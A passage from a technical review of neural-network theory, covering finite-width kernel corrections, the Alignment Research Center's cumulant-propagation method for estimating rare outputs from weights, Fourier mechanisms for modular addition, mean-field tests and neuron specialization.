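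Multiplying a kernel by a constant does not change how much each training label contributes to the average prediction, so that average is the same as in the infinite network. Only the variance changes, by a factor of $q$, or $u_0^L$ in a network with $L$ hidden layers, where $u_0$ is the factor for each layer. To explain the network's outputs, an auditor could therefore keep the infinite-width account of which examples mattered and correct its error bars.

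Li and Sompolinsky stress that no single rescaling captures how learning changes the statistics of the hidden kernels. When there are fewer examples than neurons, the output weights alone can fit the labels using random hidden features, but when there are more, the hidden weights have to change. Test error varies smoothly as the number of examples passes the number of neurons, so an auditor could not tell from test error that fitting the labels had come to require changes in the hidden weights.

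### Beyond one rescaling factor

Later work extends kernel renormalization to other architectures. *Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action* (2024) uses a single data-dependent factor for networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (2024) describes networks that need more than one factor. Networks with several outputs need a matrix of factors, which can couple the outputs. Convolutional networks need a separate factor for each pair of image locations, so training can change which parts of two images make them count as similar. In convolutional networks, the correction therefore changes the explanation of a prediction as well as its error bar.

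Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, assume that each layer's kernel in a deep nonlinear network fluctuates as it would in a linear network. With this approximation, they need at most one factor per layer for a network with a single output. They tested it against networks of width 200, with up to about 10 layers and 500 examples, sampled from the Bayesian distribution. Averaged over three datasets, the theory accounted for 95 to 99 percent of the mean squared gap in training and test loss between the infinite-width predictions and the sampled networks.

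An ordinary first-order correction could not have worked in some of these tests. For ReLU networks trained on random data, the difference between the infinite-width error and the measured error changed sign as depth increased, near three layers. A correction of the form $\alpha L A_1$, with a constant $A_1$, has the same sign at every depth, so it cannot account for this change.

The renormalized theory also fails for some deep networks. With 2.5 examples per neuron and six or more ReLU layers, Baglioni and colleagues saw training and test error drop suddenly on CIFAR-10, while their theory predicted smooth curves. The drop became sharper when they increased width and data together, so it is not an artifact of small networks. Four sampling algorithms gave the same result. Before the drop, the network could stay on a plateau for up to millions of updates and appear to have settled. An auditor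 who fitted a theory to the network on the plateau would have no warning that the network could still change state.

Sharp changes can also involve individual features. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) considers networks whose width is proportional to the input dimension $d$, learning from a teacher network of the same kind. A heuristic argument suggests that a teacher feature becomes learnable only when its signal-to-noise ratio passes a threshold set by the nonlinearity. Below that threshold, the feature adds an error proportional to its squared strength, regardless of how the rest of training goes. Above it, that error falls to about $d/n$. As data accumulate, features cross the threshold one at a time, and the test error falls in steps.

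A smooth correction to the state before the network learns a feature does not describe the state after it learns that feature. If the network learns by specialization, some neurons align to the feature. The earlier description has no such neurons, so it cannot be used to estimate the effect of removing them.

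## Rare outputs: predicting behaviour from the weights without sampling

Finite-width corrections mostly improve predictions of typical values, such as an average loss or the variance of a kernel. The probability of a rare output depends on the far tail of a distribution, where an approximation that is accurate near the mean can be wrong by a large factor.

Suppose an output is the sum of contributions from 100 hidden neurons, each drawn independently from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The sum has mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and by the central limit theorem it is approximately Gaussian. The table gives the number of inputs per million on which the output exceeds a threshold. The last column uses a correction for skew derived below.

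| Threshold, in standard deviations above the mean | Actual | Gaussian estimate | Gaussian with skew correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 486,700 | 500,000 | 486,700 |
| 1 | 158,300 | 158,700 | 158,700 |
| 3 | 2,750 | 1,350 | 2,530 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 0.29 | 1.5 |

The Gaussian probability is never off by more than about 1.3 percentage points, but at five standard deviations it is too low by a factor of 20. The central limit theorem guarantees only a small absolute error, which can still be large relative to the probability of an event this rare. Adding neurons reduces this relative error slowly. With 10,000 neurons, the estimate at five standard deviations would still be about a third too low.

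Sampling is unbiased but takes many runs when the output is rare. If an auditor runs the network on $m$ random inputs, the observed frequency of an output with probability $p$ has a typical relative error of $1/\sqrt{mp}$. Measuring a one-in-a-million output to within 30 percent therefore takes about 11 million runs.

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, wants to calculate such probabilities from a network's weights without running the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for fully connected networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The Gaussian process limit describes the output on a fixed input across many random networks, whereas Wu and colleagues use the weights of one network to estimate its average output across many inputs, which is closer to what an auditor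 would ask.

### Cumulants and one ReLU neuron

Their method, cumulant propagation, starts by treating the activations in each layer as Gaussian and then tracks how they deviate from that. Cumulants measure the deviations. For a single variable $Z$, the first cumulant is the mean $\mu$, the second is the variance $\sigma^2$, and the third is

$$\kappa_3=\mathbb E\big[(Z-\mu)^3\big],$$

which is positive when the upper tail is longer than the lower one. The fourth is $\mathbb E[(Z-\mu)^4]-3\sigma^4$. Several variables also have joint cumulants: the second-order ones are covariances, and the third-order ones are averages of products of three deviations from the mean. For a Gaussian, every cumulant above the second order is zero.

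Cumulants pass through a weight matrix exactly. If $z=Wx$, then

$$\kappa[z_i,z_j,z_k]=\sum_{a,b,c}W_{ia}W_{jb}W_{kc}\,\kappa[x_a,x_b,x_c].$$

Random weights have mixed signs, so most of the terms cancel and the higher cumulants shrink as the layer widens.

The nonlinearity $\phi$ is harder to handle. Hermite polynomials suit the task because, under a standard Gaussian, the product of any two different ones averages to zero. The first four are $1$, $u$, $u^2-1$ and $u^3-3u$. Let $Y$ be a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as $Z$. The Hermite expansion of $\phi$ is

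$$\phi(z)=\sum_{k\ge0}\frac{c_k\,\sigma^k}{k!}\,\mathrm{He}_k\!\Big(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\Big),\qquad c_k=\frac1{\sigma^k}\,\mathbb E\Big[\phi(Y)\,\mathrm{He}_k\!\Big(\frac{Y-\mu}{\sigma}\Big)\Big].$$

Averaging over the real $Z$ instead of $Y$ gives

$$\mathbb E[\phi(Z)]\approx c_0+\frac{c_3\,\kappa_3}{6}+\frac{c_4\,\kappa_4}{24}+\dots$$

The first term is the Gaussian estimate, and the others correct it.

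Take the sum of 100 neurons from the table, shift and rescale it so that it has mean −1 and variance 1, and feed it to a ReLU neuron. Its third cumulant is 0.2. For a ReLU with this input, $c_0=0.0833$ and $c_3=0.242$, so the estimated average output is

$$0.0833+\frac{0.242\times0.2}{6}=0.0914.$$

The exact value is 0.0911. The Gaussian estimate is about 9 percent too low, and one correction brings it within half a percent.

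If we replace the ReLU with a threshold function, which outputs 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, the same formula gives the last column of the table. At five standard deviations, the third-cumulant correction raises the estimate from 0.29 to 1.5 per million. This is still below the actual 5.9 per million because higher cumulants matter more further into the tail.

The algorithm also has to pass covariances through the nonlinearity. Take two ReLU neurons with jointly Gaussian inputs of mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1. The covariance of their outputs is

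$$\sum_{k\ge1}\frac{c_k^2}{k!}\,(0.1)^k=0.025+0.0008+\dots,$$

so the first term is about 97 percent of the answer. In a random network, covariances between different neurons shrink as $1/\sqrt N$, which makes the later terms matter even less. For the variance of a single neuron's output, however, the series has 1 in place of 0.1. The first term then gives 0.25 instead of the correct 0.341, and widening the layer does not help. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances, and higher cumulants with repeated neurons, by a separate expansion. When they removed this step and a related adjustment for odd orders, the error stopped falling with width.

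The full procedure starts from the input distribution, whose covariance is the identity matrix and whose higher cumulants are zero. It alternates the two steps through every layer, tracking cumulants up to a chosen order $K$, then reads off the mean at the output.

### The cost compared with sampling

At fixed depth, the mean squared error of this estimate falls as $1/N^K$. Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs to reach a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, and each run takes about $N^2$ operations. The comparison is therefore

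$$\text{sampling: }\frac{N^2}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad\text{cumulant propagation: }\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to constant factors. Wu and colleagues proved the second figure for polynomial nonlinearities, on average over random weights, when $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/N^2$. The saving depends on storing the higher cumulants in a factored form, since a layer of 256 neurons has nearly 17 million third-order entries if they are all written out.

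The theorem guarantees an advantage only at sufficiently large width, so they also tested ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples per network as the reference. With four hidden layers, the best versions of the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. With eight hidden layers, the method began to lose to sampling when $K$ reached 4.

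These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that its unoptimized code often runs slower than sampling.

### Outputs beyond the reach of sampling

To test rare outputs, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU layer of the four-layer networks with a threshold at 3, so that the average output became the probability of exceeding 3. They set $K=3$ and compared the result with an estimate from 5,695 samples, which took a similar amount of compute.

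For an output with a probability of 1.8 in a million, that many samples will contain no example 99 percent of the time, and the estimate will be zero. The rest of the time, the estimate will be at least a hundred times too high. The root-mean-square error is ten times the true probability, so an auditor would do better to ignore the samples and estimate zero.

Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30 percent at probabilities of about one in 570,000. It outperformed every alternative tested until the probabilities approached one in 57 million. At still lower probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero.

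One alternative used samples to estimate the mean and variance of the threshold's input, then calculated the tail probability from a Gaussian fitted to them. Most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Also estimating the third cumulant from samples reduced the error, and calculating it from the weights reduced it further. However, the 30 percent figure is an average over outputs of similar probability in many random networks, so it does not bound the error for any single output.

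### Deeper networks

The error of cumulant propagation grows with depth, unlike sampling error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for $L$ hidden layers of width $N$, its mean squared error is at most a constant times $(L/N)^K$. When $K=3$, going from 4 to 32 layers at the same width would multiply this bound by 512. The depth-to-width ratio $L/N$ also controls corrections to the fixed kernel.

In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center opened the problem to outsiders with a contest to estimate the average outputs of random networks within a computing budget. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that the center's methods break down as depth grows and that it expects the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. The warm-up round used networks with width 256 and 8 layers. Phase 1 raised the depth to 32, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge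 is LIVE*.

Sampling did better than expected. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey, cites measurements in which the advantage of the center's own third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to an unstable 1.3-fold at 32.

*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes one contestant's estimator, which tracks means, covariances and part of the third cumulant, with corrections learned from other random networks. Its mean squared error was about four times that of an improved form of sampling that used the same amount of arithmetic. But when Pepper supplied the true means and covariances at every layer, the same kind of estimator beat sampling by a factor of 4.7. The single-layer formulas were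 therefore accurate enough, and the estimator did worse than sampling because of errors in the means and covariances passed from layer to layer. Tracking the full third cumulant would have taken between 1.4 and 3.4 times the total arithmetic allowed.

Phase 2 used networks of width 1,024 with 16 layers, the same depth-to-width ratio as the four-layer networks of width 256. *Everything we tried*, by the contestant 504aldo, reports that cumulant propagation scored about 200 times better than sampling on the contest's combined measure of error and computation. The method carried the third cumulant through all the layers and approximated the fourth from the covariances. Setting the third cumulant to zero at only the last layer made the error ten times larger. The contest scored average outputs, so it did not test whether these gains extend to rare ones.

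### Why trained weights are harder

All of these networks had random weights, and the method depends on that. The Alignment Research Center explains that in a trained network, specific higher-order deviations from a Gaussian can become much more important, and the algorithm would have to track them.

A single learned feature can cause a large error in the estimated probability of a rare output. Suppose an output follows a standard Gaussian except on one input in a million, where the feature adds 10. The output then exceeds 6 on about one input in a million. Its mean and variance hardly change, so a Gaussian estimate gives about one in a billion. Including the third and fourth cumulants raises the estimate to only about 1.5 in a billion.

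Tracking every higher cumulant is not practical either. Suppose eleven neurons carry ten independent random bits and the parity of those bits. Any ten of the eleven are independent, so every joint cumulant of distinct neurons below the eleventh order is zero. Now suppose a later neuron fires only when all ten bits are $+1$ and the parity is $-1$. This never happens, because the parity of ten $+1$ bits is $+1$, but an estimate that stops below the eleventh order gives a firing rate of one input in 2,048. There are too many possible groups of bits to cover them all, as with the sparse parities that fixed kernels cannot learn efficiently, so the algorithm would need to be given the group that the network uses.

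To remedy this, the center proposes giving the estimator "advice" that identifies the deviations worth tracking. A second algorithm would update this advice at each training step. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the intended sequence: detect structure as training adds it, convert it into advice, estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to reduce that estimate. An auditor who received only the final weights would not have the training history this plan relies on.

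The advice might be a more structured distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly have come, with random weights as the simplest case. The researchers doubt that this works quite as stated, because a network could begin by scrambling its own weights with a hard-to-invert function. A short description of the weights would then not reveal what the scrambled values do.

The plan is still mostly unrealized. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, report progress on trained two-layer networks, but Wu and colleagues list trained networks as a key open challenge, along with input distributions that have no formula. According to the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, the largest trained model the center more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and it has failed to fully explain one with 432. The center judges an explanation by whether it yields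 an accurate estimate of the model's loss.

The program also rests on a conjecture, the matching sampling principle, that an estimate based on a network's mechanisms can always do at least as well as sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026), published in December, gives a counterexample to a stronger version, that such an estimate always beats sampling. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample, and the researchers verified it in the proof checker Lean. It does not refute the original principle, but the researchers had hoped to use the stronger version as a precise search target for AI systems, since "mechanistic" has no formal definition yet.

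For trained language models, the most direct evidence comes from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, an earlier paper that Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton published in 2025. They tried to estimate how often small transformers would rank a particular unlikely token first. Some of their methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolated into its tail. Others used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare token and corrects for how unlikely those inputs are. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. However, it can miss a behaviour entirely if the search never finds an input that triggers it.

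## Small tasks where the learned mechanism is known

In most trained networks, nobody knows the learned mechanism, so researchers can check a theory only against the network's outputs. A few small tasks are exceptions. For addition modulo a prime, researchers have worked out what individual neurons compute, so they can check whether an infinite-width theory predicts both the mechanism and the loss.

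### How a small network adds

Modular addition takes two numbers from 0 to $p-1$, where $p$ is prime, and returns the remainder when their sum is divided by $p$. With $p=7$, the sum of 3 and 6 is 9, so the answer is 2. The network receives each number as a list of $p$ entries with a single 1, so nothing in the input shows that 3 is next to 4.

In 2023 Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered small transformers trained on this task. Memana (2026) recounts in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that the transformers place each number on a circle and add by rotating. The number $n$ gets the angle $\omega n$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/p$ and the whole number $k$ is the frequency. Adding two numbers adds their angles, and a full turn returns to the start, just as remainders wrap around at $p$. The network can then score each candidate answer $j$ by $\cos(\omega(x+y-j))$,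 which is highest for the correct answer.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found a similar mechanism in a two-layer network with 512 ReLU neurons and $p=23$. They trained it with AdamW, a standard variant of gradient descent, on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Each neuron's incoming weights ended up following a cosine of a single frequency, $\cos(\omega n+\phi)$, and its outgoing weights followed a cosine of the same frequency with twice the phase. If the nonlinearity is a square, which makes the algebra easier, such a neuron adds to candidate $j$ an amount proportional to

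$$\cos^2\!\Big(\frac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\Big)\Big[\cos(\omega(x+y-j))+2\cos(\omega j+2\phi)+\cos(\omega(x+y+j)+4\phi)\Big].$$

The first term in the bracket is the useful score. The other two are noise that depends on the neuron's phase $\phi$, and they cancel across neurons whose phases are evenly spread. Three neurons per frequency, with phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, are enough for this cancellation.

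For $3+6$ modulo 7, there are three distinct frequencies. The table gives the scores after the noise terms cancel, with the totals all rescaled by the same factor.

| Candidate answer | Useful score at frequency 1 | Total over all frequencies, with the front factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −1 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −1 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.75 |

A single frequency gives the neighbours of the correct answer fairly high scores. Adding the other frequencies removes those high scores, but the front factor creates smaller peaks at 5 and 6, the remainders of $6+6$ and $3+3$. An auditor who knows this mechanism can therefore predict the network's runner-up answers as well as its top answer. Researchers call the version with a factor that depends on $x-y$ the pizza, and the version without one the clock.

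This mechanism suits a population theory. In the 512-neuron network, all 11 frequencies appeared, the phases within each frequency were spread almost evenly, and no neuron was much stronger than the others. If a frequency has $n$ neurons with evenly spread phases, removing one leaves uncancelled noise of at most $3/(n-1)$ of the remaining signal. This bound is 150 percent for three neurons and 7 percent for 46, the average number per frequency in the trained network.

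He and colleagues also tested the mechanism by swapping the nonlinearity after training. Spread-out phases should cancel the odd part of any nonlinearity and keep the even part. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent when they replaced ReLU with the absolute value or the square. It fell to about 4 percent, chance level for 23 possible answers, when they used the identity function or the cube, which have no even part.

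### Fourier features from a population theory

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derive Fourier features without using trained weights. The network has two layers, squares each neuron's input, and uses separate incoming weights for the two numbers being added. It is trained on the complete addition table with Langevin dynamics on squared error, run to equilibrium. The theory holds the average kernel and the remaining error fixed, then treats the neurons as independent draws from one distribution. That distribution must reproduce the assumed kernel and error.

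Adding the same constant to an input and to the answer leaves the task's table unchanged, and this symmetry means the kernel's eigenvectors must be Fourier waves of definite frequency. A second symmetry, multiplying both inputs and the answer by the same nonzero number, gives every frequency in the target the same eigenvalue. The remaining error is therefore $a$ times the target, where $a$ is 1 when the network has learned nothing and 0 when it has learned everything.

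Let $s$ be the squared amplitude of one frequency in a neuron's weights, assumed equal for both inputs. The negative log-probability of that amplitude is then

$$S(s)=p\Big(s-u\,a^2s^2+\frac{\gamma}{3}s^3\Big),\qquad u=\frac{2\sigma_a^2p^2}{N\sigma^4}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the strength of the training noise and $\sigma_a^2$ sets the size of the outgoing weights. The first term penalizes large weights, the second favors weights that reduce the error, and the third adds a penalty that stops the weights from growing without limit.

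When $u$ is small, $S$ is lowest at $s=0$. The neurons fluctuate randomly around that point, and the network behaves like a Gaussian process. Its kernel gives equal weight to $(p-1)^2$ waves, only a few of which make up the target, so the network needs on the order of $p^2$ examples to learn the target. The whole table has $p^2$ entries, so the network can do little more than memorize it.

### A transition between two kinds of solution

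Grokking is a network's sudden improvement on unseen examples long after it has memorized its training data. Rubin and colleagues treat it as a change in the equilibrium state that occurs when noise, data or width passes a threshold.

Lowering the noise increases $u$, which deepens a second minimum of $S$ well away from $s=0$. At the threshold, the two minima are equally deep, and a neuron's amplitude can jump from near zero to a large value without passing through stable values in between. This is a first-order transition, like the condensation of vapour, in which droplets appear while the rest remains gas.

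The network then enters a mixed phase. As more amplitudes move to the second minimum, the remaining error $a$ shrinks, which reduces the advantage of moving. The two minima stay level if $a^2/\sigma^4$ stays constant, so the error falls in proportion to $\sigma^2$. For $p=401$ and a width of 1,000, the calculated mixed phase begins at $\sigma^2\approx0.227$ and ends at about 0.175. Proportionality would leave 77 percent of the error at the end, close to the 70 percent that Rubin and colleagues calculate.

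These thresholds are predictions, because the paper includes no training experiments on modular addition. It states only that the predicted cosine weights agree with those in Gromov's 2023 experiments. The calculation also uses every sum in the table, so it cannot measure generalization to unseen sums.

The measured thresholds come from a companion task, in which a network learns a linear function plus a cubic correction. With 700 neurons and 3,000 examples, the theory's critical value of 30.2 for the corresponding $u$ implies a noise threshold of about 0.18. Rubin and colleagues trained ensembles of 200 networks at several sizes and saw a transition develop around 0.18 that sharpened as they scaled the system up. The predicted distribution of neurons also matched the measured one well before the transition.

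Changing the width can also cause the transition, because width appears in the denominator of $u$. In another experiment on the companion task, with 600 examples, narrowing the network from 2,800 to 700 neurons produced the new minima. At 700 neurons the test loss also fell sharply late in training, as in grokking. Widening a network while holding the other settings fixed can therefore remove the features an auditor wants to explain.

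In *Mean field sequence*, Vaintrob and Greenspan (2026) describe the modular-addition account as complete and "experimentally verified to extremely high precision". But Rubin and colleagues made their precise comparison on the companion task, so the comparison supports the general method more strongly than it supports the modular-addition thresholds.

### Where the predicted mechanism differs

The theory and the reverse-engineered network both use Fourier features, but they describe different systems:

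| | He and colleagues' trained network | Rubin and colleagues' theory |
|---|---|---|
| Prime and width | 23 and 512 | 401 and 1,000 |
| Nonlinearity | ReLU | Square |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
| Training | AdamW | Langevin dynamics to equilibrium |
| Weights for the two inputs | Shared | Separate |
| Extra penalty | None | Sixth power of each frequency's amplitude |

With separate weights for the two inputs, each neuron has an independent phase for each input. Averaging over both phases removes the factor that depends on $x-y$, so the theory's average output is a multiple of the target, with no extra peaks at $2x$ and $2y$. Applied to He and colleagues' network, this theory would predict the right answers but not the next-highest outputs.

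The extra penalty affects what individual neurons learn. Rubin and colleagues chose it so that each frequency has its own formula, which makes the 200 distinct frequencies in a neuron independent and lets one neuron carry several. Past the second threshold, where $s=0$ becomes very unlikely, their formula implies that a typical neuron carries nearly all of them. In He and colleagues' network, each neuron carried only one. The population theory thus recovers the right features but not how the trained network divides them among neurons. Rubin and colleagues report qualitatively similar results with a more natural penalty, using a further approximation.

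### The same task under ordinary gradient descent

An equilibrium theory does not describe how training reaches the equilibrium. He et al. analysed the early stage of gradient descent in networks with small initial weights and squared nonlinearities. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. A frequency grows faster if it starts larger and if its incoming and outgoing phases are better aligned, and its lead increases until it dominates. An auditor with the initial weights could predict which frequency each neuron will learn, whereas a population theory predicts only the share of neurons at each frequency.

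Those shares are informative in a wide network. If each of 512 neurons is randomly assigned one of 11 frequencies, each frequency gets about 46 neurons, give or take 6, and the chance that any frequency is missing is negligible. With 23 neurons, an average of 1.2 frequencies would be missing. He and colleagues say that a network does not need to be very wide to learn the task, but that width makes its mechanism much easier to interpret.

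A network with one neuron may not converge to a single frequency, as Memana shows with a counterexample. An earlier theorem that derives Fourier features differently assumes a width of at least $4(p-1)$, or 88 neurons for $p=23$.

To study grokking during training, He and colleagues trained a network on three quarters of the addition table with strong weight decay, the pull towards zero that Langevin dynamics also includes. The network first memorized pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, such as $3+6$ and $6+3$, while test accuracy fell from 5 percent to zero. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron, and the test loss dropped sharply. After about 10,000 steps, weight decay became the main force and slowly brought test accuracy close to perfect. Rubin and colleagues' theory predicts which states are stable, but not these times. *Grokking phase transitions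 in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2024) derives an exact distribution of grokking times in simpler rule-learning models.

Other theories derive Fourier features from gradient dynamics. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts that they emerge one after another in a two-layer network with squared nonlinearities. *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training* (2025) uses the mean-field equation for how the distribution of neurons evolves. Such mean-field accounts, according to He and colleagues, describe a simpler process that leaves out the competition within each finite neuron. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that an analysis that starts by writing the weights as Fourier waves already assumes that those waves matter. It traces the selection of frequencies to the training data, some of which has corrupted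 labels. Rubin and colleagues' symmetry argument also avoids this assumption, but it needs the complete table because removing some of the sums breaks the exact symmetry.

A correctly identified mechanism can still predict the wrong loss. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studies ReLU networks whose incoming weights resemble square waves more than cosines. Some were trained with so much label noise that their accuracy was only 0.40 percent, yet idealized networks built from their extracted phases reached 95.8 percent. The phases were evidently present in the trained weights, but the idealized networks were wrong about nearly every output of the trained ones. An auditor should therefore compare an idealized mechanism with the network's own outputs, including its mistakes, and not only with the correct answers.

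### Retraining neurons one at a time

A population theory assumes that each neuron responds to the rest of the network as a fixed background. Vaintrob and Greenspan tested this assumption directly in a wide two-layer network with a nonlinearity that levels off at both ends, trained on a task with two-dimensional inputs and effectively unlimited data. The neurons' incoming weights, plotted as points, formed a clover-leaf shape, far from the round cloud that a Gaussian process would give.

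Vaintrob and Greenspan then froze the network and independently trained 2,048 new neurons, each from its own random start, to fit the difference between the target and the frozen network's output. They combined these neurons into a new network, whose weights formed the same clover leaf and whose loss was very similar.

The earlier network of single-number neurons shows why this test is demanding. Its output is the average of its neurons, and its target is 1. Suppose that weight decay balances the gradient when a neuron equals nine times the remaining error. A background with an average of 0.9 leaves an error of 0.1, so a new neuron settles at 0.9 and matches it. A background with an average of 0.8 leaves an error of 0.2, so the new neuron settles at 1.8 and doesn't match. A new neuron therefore matches the background only if the background is self-consistent. In Vaintrob and Greenspan's experiment,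 new neurons trained against a more Gaussian background likewise failed to match it.

Passing the test is good evidence that, given the background, the neurons did not need to coordinate. It also suggests that they are interchangeable samples. If one neuron alone supplied an important feature, the remaining error would contain little of that feature, so the new neurons would probably not learn it and the combined network would have a higher loss. On sparse parity, where a few neurons come to dominate, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) found in *A simple mean field model of feature learning* that an independent-neuron theory predicted the onset of feature learning but underestimated the later gains.

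The test provides weaker evidence about where the background came from, because the frozen network already contains the solution. It does not show that the theory could have found that solution from the task alone, or that no other self-consistent solution exists. The test can also miss rare roles. If one neuron in 2,048 has a certain role, a fresh sample of 2,048 will contain no such neuron 37 percent of the time, and the average loss may not reveal its absence.

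The published experiment covers one small task in a two-layer network. Vaintrob and Greenspan acknowledge that a two-layer network is a special case because its neurons are simple to describe. In a deeper network, new neurons in one layer would change the inputs to the next. Vaintrob and Greenspan expect the approach to extend to deeper networks and plan to show this in later posts.

### Many circuits on the same neurons

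A language model performs many tasks at once and may represent more features than it has neurons. It can do this through superposition, in which each feature is a direction spread over many neurons and the directions overlap. Vaintrob proposes that each circuit in such a network could follow its own mean-field theory, as if it were the only circuit using the network's full width. The other circuits would affect it mainly by adding regularization, a penalty on large weights.

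Interference can produce such a penalty. Suppose a circuit with weights of size $w$ adds an error of about $cw$, with a random sign, to the outputs of $M$ other circuits. These errors add about $Mc^2w^2$ to the total squared error. Weight decay also adds a term proportional to $w^2$, so each circuit would behave as if its weight decay were stronger. If so, an auditor could study the circuits separately after correcting the weight decay strength.

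Vaintrob's January 2026 essay *A tale of three theories* reports the main experiment so far. Each input has 3,072 coordinates, all zero except for two or three ones, plus a little noise that the network has to remove. The hidden layer has only 1,024 neurons, so the features have to share them. Two features with random directions across the whole layer would typically overlap by about 3 percent.

The trained incoming weights formed clusters near 0 and near plus or minus 1.5, in good agreement with the theory. The assignment of weights to clusters looked random, because no arrangement could keep all 3,072 directions from interfering. A comparison network with more neurons than features did not have this problem, and its weights took only five values, apart from small numerical errors.

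The agreement was weaker within the clusters. The theory, which is still unpublished, predicts a Gaussian spread around each centre. The central cluster looked roughly Gaussian, but the outer two seemed to have further structure. Vaintrob suggests that the network may be too small for the theory or that the theory leaves out some regularity. Even an exact Gaussian prediction would describe only the distribution of weights. The interference between two particular features depends on the arrangement of weights reached in a particular training run, so an auditor would have to calculate it from those weights.

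The setup also suited the theory because it used an unusual nonlinearity, $\tanh^3$, and a specially balanced loss. When Vaintrob used a more conventional nonlinearity and loss, some weights became correlated, so the theory would have to describe neurons in pairs.

Every feature in this experiment needs the same simple operation, so the result does not yet support the proposal for circuits that compute different things. That case is harder in at least one respect. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports, citing Adler and Shavit (2024), that for certain families of sparse logical tasks, a network that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers.

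## When a few neurons do most of the work

A population average is reliable only when many neurons contribute to it. For some simple targets, theorists can now use the width, the input dimension and the parametrization to estimate how many neurons will carry a learned feature.

### Three patterns in a hidden layer

Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, make this estimate for networks at the equilibrium of Langevin dynamics. Their simplest example has one hidden layer, the prefactor $1/\sqrt N$, and a nonlinearity that levels off at both ends. Each input $x$ has $d$ independent Gaussian coordinates. The target depends only on $u=w_*\cdot x$, where $w_*$ is a single fixed direction, and is the third Hermite polynomial, $u^3-3u$, rescaled to have variance 1.

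They compare three patterns that the hidden neurons could follow:

1. All neurons keep the Gaussian distribution they had before training.
2. All neurons stay Gaussian with mean zero, but the variance of their weights along $w_*$ grows by a factor $D$.
3. A number $M$ of neurons specialize, each reaching an overlap $w_i\cdot w_*$ of about 1, while the others stay as they were.

To choose between the patterns, Rubin and colleagues consider how a random network could match the target by chance. If the probability of a match is $e^{-E}$, learning needs at least about $2\kappa E/k$ examples to outweigh this improbability, where $\kappa$ is the strength of the training noise and $k$ is the mean squared error of random networks. The pattern with the smallest $E$ is the most likely way for a random network to match the target, so they expect to find it in the trained network.

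### Ten neurons in ten thousand

Before training, a neuron's overlap with $w_*$ is a Gaussian number with variance $1/d$. An overlap of 1 is $\sqrt d$ standard deviations from zero, so it adds $d/2$ to $E$, and $M$ such neurons add $Md/2$. The outgoing weights must then combine these neurons into an output of size 1. With the prefactor $1/\sqrt N$, the random contributions of $M$ neurons sum to a number with variance of about $M/N$, so reaching 1 adds about $N/(2M)$. Without the constants,

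$$E(M) = Md + \frac NM .$$

The slope, $d-N/M^2$, is zero at

$$M=\sqrt{\frac Nd},\qquad E=2\sqrt{Nd}.$$

For 10,000 neurons and 100 input dimensions, $M$ is 10, or 0.1 percent of the layer. Ten specialized neurons give $E=1{,}000+1{,}000=2{,}000$. A single specialized neuron would give $E=100+10{,}000=10{,}100$, because its outgoing weight would have to be extremely large. A hundred specialized neurons would give the same total, $10{,}000+100$, because so many neurons would need improbable incoming weights.

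The other two patterns do much worse. An unchanged neuron has a squared overlap of about $1/d$ with $w_*$, and its response to the cubic target depends on the cube of that squared overlap, so $E$ is about $d^3$. Amplifying the variance reduces $E$ to $(d/D)^3$ but adds about $D$ for each of the $N$ neurons.

| Pattern | $E$ without constants | Value for $N=10{,}000$, $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $d^3$ | 1,000,000 |
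| Amplified | $ND+(d/D)^3$ | about 55,000, at $D\approx4$ |
| Specialized | $Md+N/M$ | 2,000, at $M=10$ |

The unchanged pattern wins only when $N$ is much larger than $d^5$, or ten billion neurons in this example.

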